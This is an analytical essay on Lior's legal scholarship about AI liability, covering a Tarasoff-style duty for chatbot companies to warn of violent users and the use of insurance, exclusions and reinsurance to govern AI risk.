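Lior still relies on respondeat superior and repeats much of her 2020 argument in almost the same words. She now accepts that an AI agent may have several purposes, but she still says it has "no frolics to engage in," even when misaligned. (A frolic is a private detour, like the courier's Sunday trip in the van.) She repeats the control test and the prediction that liability will move toward operators.

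Lior sets aside negligence because courts can't yet apply Learned Hand's formula to AI. There is no agreement on what precautions are available, how likely an accident is or how bad it would be. She calls the task "not impossible, but difficult." Negligence is the ordinary rule for accidents, so this is a large exception for an essay that defends existing doctrine.

Lior cites workers' compensation programs as evidence that tort law adapted to industrial accidents, but legislatures created those programs largely to replace injured workers' lawsuits against their employers.

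The study of 559 federal opinions that Douglas mentions, in which judges relied mainly on existing doctrine, is weaker evidence for Lior's view than it might seem, because the judges had few alternatives. According to *How US Courts Are Shaping the Legal Framework for AI*, legislators introduced 1,080 AI bills in 2025 and most didn't become law. Judges in that position would use existing doctrine whether or not it worked well. A better test would be how often people injured by AI recover their losses, but settlements make that hard to observe. One family's negligence and product liability suit against the chatbot company Character Technologies ended in a settlement in January 2026, according to the legal news service Mealey's (2026).

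### A duty to protect or warn

In 2026 Lior considered cases in which a person causes harm that an AI company had some warning of. Her model is a California case that began in 1969, when Prosenjit Poddar told his therapist that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. The therapist notified the campus police, who briefly detained Poddar and released him. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and he killed her. The California Supreme Court held in 1976 that a therapist who determines, or should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect an identifiable victim. By Lior's count in the Lawfare essay, 29 states now impose such a duty, 17 permit therapists to disclose threats, and four do neither.

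She applies this to the mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. OpenAI had suspended the shooter's ChatGPT account the previous June and considered telling the police, but decided against it because the conversations didn't meet its threshold of an immediate risk of severe physical harm to others. The New Republic's *AI Chatbots Are Unleashing Violence Among Kids* points out that no American law required a report and that OpenAI had set the threshold itself.

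Lior would also consider extending the duty to users who may harm themselves. She discusses a lawsuit against Google by the father of Jonathan Gavalas, who took his own life. According to the complaint, Google's systems flagged the son's account 38 times in five weeks, but no one restricted it. A company could meet its duty in such a case by limiting access or alerting the authorities or a designated emergency contact.

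An obvious privacy objection is that a broad duty could turn a chatbot company into a surveillance service for the police, because it holds intimate conversations with millions of people, far more than a therapist treats. Lior replies that the duty should cover only conversations that automated systems already flag. She expects companies to make everything else inaccessible to their own staff to reassure customers. She also argues that AI companies have weaker confidentiality obligations than therapists, so disclosure conflicts less with their other duties. That is true for now, but it means her proposal depends on a weakness in privacy law that many people want to fix.

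False alarms are a harder problem. Suppose that a chatbot has 500 million users and 500 of them are planning an attack. A system that catches 90% of the attackers and wrongly flags just 0.1% of everyone else will flag 450 attackers and about 500,000 harmless people. If human reviewers then clear 99% of the harmless people and keep 90% of the attackers, the company will still report about 5,000 harmless people along with 405 attackers. (These numbers are invented, and the real ones could be better or worse.)

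In her May column *AI is already helping people plan mass shootings*, Lior (2026) accepts that false positives could be numerous and have real consequences. She would limit the duty to cases that humans have reviewed and perhaps begin with the most serious and credible threats. *Between 988 and 911*, a report listed by the Social Science Research Council, similarly proposes that companies refer only credible, specific and imminent threats. But OpenAI's own threshold also required immediate danger, and the company says the Tumbler Ridge conversations did not meet it. A duty narrow enough to avoid most false reports might therefore not have produced a report in the case that prompted the debate.

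A report might not have helped much anyway. CIGI's *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?* recounts that the police already knew the shooter well, had made several mental-health calls to the home, and had seized guns there, which their lawful owner then petitioned to get back. The police knew about Poddar too, but nobody warned Tarasoff. Chatbot companies will often be unable to warn a potential victim because, as Lior concedes, many violent conversations don't identify one.

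Lior also recognizes that companies might stop monitoring to avoid learning anything that would create a duty. She expects courts to reject such willful blindness, but to do that they would have to require some monitoring, which would make the duty wider than the one she proposes. Her strict liability rule doesn't have this problem, because ignorance is no defense under it. But that rule covers only harm that an AI entity causes, and a chatbot that merely received a confession hasn't caused the shooting.

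The first obstacle in court is whether the company owes any duty. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Will Your "Smart" Devices and AI Apps Have a Legal Duty* calls a similar duty for AI therapy apps legally plausible, since state courts developed the therapist's duty themselves. Applying such a duty to general-purpose chatbots would extend it further. In October 2026, Mealey's reported on a suit against OpenAI over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. The accused gunman had allegedly discussed his weapon with ChatGPT, and OpenAI argues that Florida imposes no duty to prevent other people's conduct. The California court avoided that general rule by relying on the special relationship between therapist and patient. Lior would need a court to find a comparable relationship between a chatbot company and its users.

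## Insurance as a way to govern AI

Courts deal with a company after somebody has been hurt and has sued. An insurer has to judge the company earlier, when deciding whether to sell it a policy and at what price, so the insurer may be able to prevent the accident. Most of Lior's longer articles since 2022 are about how to use that opportunity.

### How an insurer changes behavior

Suppose a firm uses an AI agent to pay its clients' bills, and the agent has a 1% chance each year of causing a client to lose $500,000. Leaving aside the insurer's expenses and profit, a fair premium is 1% of $500,000, or $5,000. A safeguard that costs $1,500 a year, such as a second program that checks large payments, would cut the chance to 0.6%. If the insurer can see that the safeguard is running, it can lower the premium to $3,000. The firm then spends $1,500 to save $2,000, so it buys the safeguard.

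If the insurer can't see the safeguard, it has to charge the same price either way, so the firm would spend $1,500 without lowering its premium. This is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care once someone else bears the loss. A firm with no insurance and plenty of money would have bought the safeguard, because it cuts the firm's expected losses by $2,000 a year. Insurance can therefore make the accident more likely when the insurer knows too little.

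Insurers try to solve this by making safeguards a condition of the policy and auditing the policyholder. In *Insuring the AI age*, Lior and Madhok (2025) cite regular bias audits and human review of high-stakes decisions as examples, and say that a firm that ignores such a condition could lose its cover. This gives firms a strong reason to comply, but if the insurer refuses to pay, the injured person may have nobody solvent left to sue.

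The insurer can also leave the firm with part of the loss. With a $100,000 deductible, the safeguard saves the firm 0.4% of $100,000, or $400 a year, which isn't enough to justify buying it. If the insurer instead charges no deductible but caps its payout at $100,000, the firm must cover the other $400,000, and the safeguard saves it $1,600 a year, just enough to justify buying it. This works only if the firm has $400,000. If it has $50,000, the safeguard saves it $200 a year and the client bears most of the loss.

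Finally, the insurer can refuse to cover the firm, which hurts most when customers won't sign a contract without seeing a policy. If nobody insists on a policy, the firms that most need an insurer's oversight are often the least likely to buy insurance. The firm with $50,000 stands to lose 1% of that without insurance, or $500 a year on average, so it has little reason to pay $3,000 for full insurance and $1,500 for a safeguard.

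Insurance can also affect how much a firm uses AI, but only if the price depends on use. A grocery store that pays a flat annual premium for its delivery robot has no reason to make fewer trips. Charging by the trip would give the store a reason, much as strict liability would if it had no insurance.

### The British model

In "Insuring AI," Lior (2022) argued that insurers should adapt the policies they already sell rather than invent a special one for AI. She thought that regulators and insurers lacked the knowledge and time to design a new scheme before AI spread, and that AI mostly takes over activities that existing policies cover. A doctor who relies on an algorithm, for example, still has malpractice insurance.

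Lior's preferred model is Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act of 2018. When an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the car's insurer pays the victim, who doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer or anyone else who is liable. The victim gets paid sooner, and companies that can afford experts argue about the software.

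The Act works well for cars because their owners already have to insure them, but no comparable general requirement covers delivery robots or chatbots. Lior would extend existing compulsory schemes to AI, but she opposes a comprehensive mandate for all businesses that make or use it. She expects most businesses with a significant effect on the public to buy insurance anyway, because they are likely to be sued. This is plausible for a supermarket chain but much less so for a start-up with $50,000.

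Lior says that the article takes no position on the right liability regime for AI, but that imposing strict liability is the best way to make sure insurers can regulate AI businesses. She reasons that businesses won't buy liability insurance unless they expect to be liable, and that under negligence, a firm that considers itself careful may go without. Strict liability could be best for insurance without being best overall, but her 2020 article makes her claim of neutrality hard to accept.

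Strict liability also makes the insurance more expensive. Mark Geistfeld, who has written on liability and insurance for self-driving cars, discusses how the two are connected in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*. If only $2,000 of the $5,000 expected loss comes from carelessness, the fair premium is $2,000 under negligence and $5,000 under strict liability. The firm's clients were already bearing the extra $3,000, so it is not a new cost to society. But if the insurer doesn't know whether the chance of an accident is 1% or 3% and assumes the worst, it will charge $15,000, and a small firm may close or carry on uninsured.

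### Mills, boilers and the cyber comparison

Lior's evidence that insurers can cope with unfamiliar technology is mostly historical. *Innovating Liability* (Lior 2023) describes how British fire insurers, who were used to covering houses and small workshops, responded to factories in the late eighteenth century. Factories concentrated far more valuable property in one place, and in the textile trade the premiums often failed to cover the losses. The insurers kept selling policies, collected information about factory fires, adjusted their prices, and influenced the design and materials of the mills.

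Steam boilers are an even better example for her. American insurers estimated that boiler explosions killed more than 7,000 people between 1833 and 1907. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, gave its policyholders safety advice, and insurers like it sent engineers to inspect boilers and gathered statistics that allowed people to compare designs. Explosions became much rarer. (Steel and engineering also improved in those decades, so the insurers can't take all the credit.)

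An engineer could examine a boiler for corrosion and be fairly confident of the result until the next visit, but a developer can change an AI model overnight. Cyber insurance is a closer but less encouraging comparison. Lior quotes Tom Baker and Anja Shortland's finding that cyber insurers became good at containing the damage from data breaches but "largely left security decisions to the insured."

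Lior's defense against the moral hazard objection is uneven. She argues that insured people still have reason to be careful because money can't fully make up for a bodily injury. That is true of drivers who could be hurt themselves, but liability insurance covers injuries to other people, and she acknowledges elsewhere in the article that moral hazard is harder to combat there. Her better argument is that policies exclude malicious or reckless conduct and that insurers make more money when their policyholders have fewer accidents.

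Avraham and Porat (2023), in *The Dark Side of Insurance*, dispute even that. An individual insurer gains when its customers have fewer accidents, but the industry as a whole needs risk, because nobody would buy fire insurance if there were no fires. They warn that insurers could lobby against technology that makes life safer, such as self-driving cars. Lior replies that public and regulatory pressure will push insurers toward safer technology anyway, and that an industry that needs risk will at least support risky innovation, though this second reply mostly concedes the point. In her 2025 study she calls this a tension at the heart of AI insurance, but says it doesn't yet seem to affect insurers' decisions.

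### When insurers will sell cover

*Innovating Liability* identifies three factors that help predict whether insurers will cover a new technology. The first is whether they can make a profit, which they can often protect with high prices, low coverage caps and exclusions. The second is what regulators have done or are likely to do. After a 1980 federal law made companies strictly liable for cleaning up old pollution, sometimes at enormous cost, pollution liability insurance disappeared. The third is whether one event could cause losses under many policies at once.

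The bill-paying example shows why the third matters so much. An insurer that covers 1,000 such firms collects $5 million a year in premiums and expects about ten losses, which also total $5 million. If the accidents are unrelated, a year with twenty losses would be very unusual. But suppose all 1,000 firms rent the same AI model, and a faulty update makes it fail everywhere on the same day. The claims total $500 million, a hundred times the annual premiums. If such a failure happens once in a hundred years, the average annual loss can still be $5 million, but the insurer can't count on having a hundred years to save for it.

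Lior considered this less serious for most emerging technologies than for cyber insurance, because those technologies can run on separate platforms. But she also wrote in the same article that AI systems run on common technologies and may share common risks. The second statement better describes an economy in which many businesses rent models from the same developers. Reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers, would spread the $500 million loss more widely but wouldn't reduce it.

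### What the industry told Lior

In *E/Insuring the AI Age*, Lior (2025) asked people in the insurance industry whether AI needs a specialized policy, how underwriting should adapt, whether existing policies cover AI risks or leave gaps, and what legislators should do.

The footnotes identify at least twelve interviewees, most by name, and date the interviews between June 2024 and February 2025. Seven worked for companies that sold or were developing AI insurance: two at Testudo and one each at Munich Re, Armilla, CoverYourAI, Relm and AiShelter. Two worked for the insurance broker WTW and two for other insurers. The twelfth was the head of insurance at WINT, which uses AI to detect water leaks.

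Lior found a great deal of "silent AI," meaning AI risk that an ordinary policy neither expressly covers nor expressly excludes. If a store's robot injures a visitor, the store's general liability insurance may well pay even if the policy doesn't mention AI. But traditional policies also leave gaps. In 2023 Samsung employees pasted confidential source code into ChatGPT. A traditional cyber policy would pay if a company leaked its customers' data, but usually not if it lost its own secrets.

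Lior's own proposal could also leave a gap in coverage. Technology companies commonly buy errors-and-omissions insurance, which covers mistakes in their products and services, and she reports that this insurance is designed around negligence. If courts adopted her rule and held a careful company strictly liable, its insurer might argue that there was no negligent error to cover. Insurers could rewrite the policies, but until they did, companies could face liability that a standard policy didn't cover.

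The interviewees disagreed about whether AI needs specialized policies, mostly according to their commercial interests. People selling AI insurance thought that AI needed affirmative cover, which expressly names the AI losses it pays for. WTW's head of cyber insurance for North America expected no separate AI policy "for years to come." Lauren Finnis, also of WTW, thought AI was too hard to define for insurers to neatly include it in a policy or exclude it. Lior reports that potential clients saw no obvious need for a separate product, and notes that each group had its own incentives.

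The founders of Testudo told her that evaluations of AI systems do little to predict lawsuits. If they are right, this is a serious problem for regulation by insurance, because an insurer pays for claims and so has little reason to offer lower premiums for a safeguard that prevents harm but doesn't reduce claims.

Daniel Woods of the cyber insurer Coalition wanted regulators to clarify what counts as AI insurance. Lior, Madhok and Calam write in *Unveiling the Quasi-Regulatory Landscape* (2025) that the risk categories in the European Union's AI Act help insurers decide what to cover, but that too much insurance regulation could make them offer less coverage.

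Lior's dozen interviews show how some well-informed people in the business were thinking, but not how common their views were, and most of these people had a commercial interest in the subject. The study also doesn't test the central claim of her work on insurance, that insurers' conditions make AI systems safer.

Lior has ties to several of the companies involved. WTW's research department supported the study, and she has since written other pieces with its staff. She reportedly consults for Relm, and she discloses in a footnote that she also consults for Testudo. These interests conflict on specialized policies, since the WTW interviewees doubted the need for them and Testudo and Relm provide them. All three companies benefit if people believe that insurance is a good way to manage AI.

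### The market in 2026

At the end of 2025, Lior and Madhok expected insurers to start explicitly covering or excluding AI in their policies. That prediction has held up well. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard forms many American insurers use, made three optional AI exclusions available for general liability policies, according to Insure Your Agent's *Does my business insurance cover AI errors*. One lets an insurer exclude generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, from the whole policy. The site, which is anonymous, also reports that W.R. Berkley introduced a much broader exclusion for policies covering directors and professional errors, and that AIG and three other insurers filed their own exclusions.

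A business can lose cover this way without changing anything it does. If its old policy didn't mention its chatbot and the insurer adds the exclusion at renewal, the chatbot is now uninsured. The grocery store's robot might fall outside a generative AI exclusion, depending on its software and how the policy defines generative AI.

Affirmative cover is growing too. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) compares 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products, endorsements and exclusions. It classifies each combination as affirmatively covered, silent or unclear, excluded, or without a public position. Sellers of affirmative cover include Munich Re, Armilla and Coalition. The comparison is more systematic than interviews, but it relies on published wording and trade reports, and insurers may handle actual claims differently.

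Much of the AI-specific insurance in Lior's study wouldn't help an injured third party. Armilla's warranty refunded a customer's license fees when a model failed to perform. CoverYourAI paid for business delays but not for bodily injury, property damage or litigation. Vouch, which insures start-ups, did cover lawsuits over AI errors and discrimination. Relm designed one policy for companies whose ordinary liability insurance excludes AI, and new exclusions of this kind should increase demand for it.

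The market for AI insurance is still small. Deloitte forecast that annual premiums worldwide would reach $4.7 billion by 2032, growing around 80% a year. At that rate, premiums would have been about $43 million in 2024. Cyber insurance is a $16.6 billion business in the United States alone, according to Abraham and Sharkey's *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Abraham and Sharkey think worries about insuring AI will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They point out that silent policies already cover some AI liability, and they expect affirmative insurance to grow as cyber insurance did. Exclusions don't refute this, because insurers also excluded cyber losses from ordinary policies before the separate market grew quickly. Abraham and Sharkey would also analyze AI losses by category, so that doubts about insuring one kind need not affect bodily injury or property damage.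 That seems right for the woman with the broken hip, because insurers have priced that kind of injury for more than a century, but it is less reassuring about the 1,000 firms with the same model.

Lior is now hard to place between the optimists and the people selling new products. She told Douglas in 2026 that "everything can be built onto existing policies," which is close to her 2022 position. But a business can't build on a policy that excludes AI unless the insurer agrees to remove the exclusion, usually for more money. Douglas also cites a report that more than 90% of insurers' AI exposure is still silent, meaning that policies neither explicitly cover nor exclude it, so most of the change in policies may be yet to come. *AI liability in practice* (Madhok and Lior, 2026), a conversation published in February, came with the comment that much of the landscape "remains unsettled."

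### Large developers and catastrophe

Insurers have the least influence over the companies that build the most powerful models. Lior predicted in 2023 that companies such as Google and Meta would mostly insure themselves, since they can pay for ordinary accidents and the largest losses exceed what the insurance market can cover. A developer that insures itself has no outside insurer to audit it or raise its premium. BP insured itself before the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010 and paid for the damage.

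A blog post from LawAI, the institute where Lior is a research affiliate, argues that liability alone won't make AI companies careful enough. They are racing for an enormous market, and when one pays for safety research, its competitors get much of the benefit. An insurer that covered several of them would have a reason to fund this research, because it would gain from fewer accidents at all of them. Trout and Dattani are also hopeful about insurance. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, they compare AI insurance to the fire insurance Benjamin Franklin promoted in Philadelphia. They want technical standards, audits and risk models that would let insurers price AI risks accurately. Dattani co-founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which is developing all three, and Trout consults for it.

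Better pricing won't help if developers don't buy insurance. The law could require them to, and the case for a mandate is strongest for rare disasters that injure outsiders. Customers can punish a company whose product keeps failing, but they can't learn from a disaster that hasn't happened yet. The mandate would have to bar a developer from using a captive, an insurer that it owns, because a captive is little more independent than the developer's own safety team. Lior's opposition to a comprehensive mandate doesn't rule out a narrow one like this, though she hasn't made it central to her proposal.

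For very large losses, Lior suggests that the government act as a reinsurer, as it has for terrorism since 2002. Under the terrorism program she describes, once losses pass $200 million, the government pays 80% of an insurer's losses above a deductible, which is 20% of the insurer's premiums for the previous year. Under those terms, the insurer in the shared model example, with $5 million in premiums and $500 million in losses, would have a deductible of $1 million. The government would pay 80% of the remaining $499 million, or about $399 million. The insurer would still owe about $101 million, about twenty times its annual premiums, so it would need a great deal of other capital or a more generous program.

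*Innovating Liability* also considers the "singularity," by which Lior means AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across many fields, may be conscious, or can improve itself. She wrote in 2023 that it was probably decades away, if it ever came. She classifies its dangers as "unknown unknowns" and admits that all three of her predictors are uncertain for it. She still predicts that insurers will try to cover it, because demand will be immense, the United States wants to lead in AI, and caps and exclusions can limit the losses. But a cap limits only the insurer's loss. A policy that pays the first $10 million of a $10 billion disaster would technically be insurance, but it would leave the victims with 99.9% of the loss.

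Lior's fallback is compulsory insurance, or a mandatory registry with a compensation fund, and the law would have to specify who pays. A fund could compensate people after a disaster if the economy survived. To make the disaster less likely, the fund would have to charge careful developers less, but for a kind of accident that has never happened, it would have no claims records from which to identify those developers.
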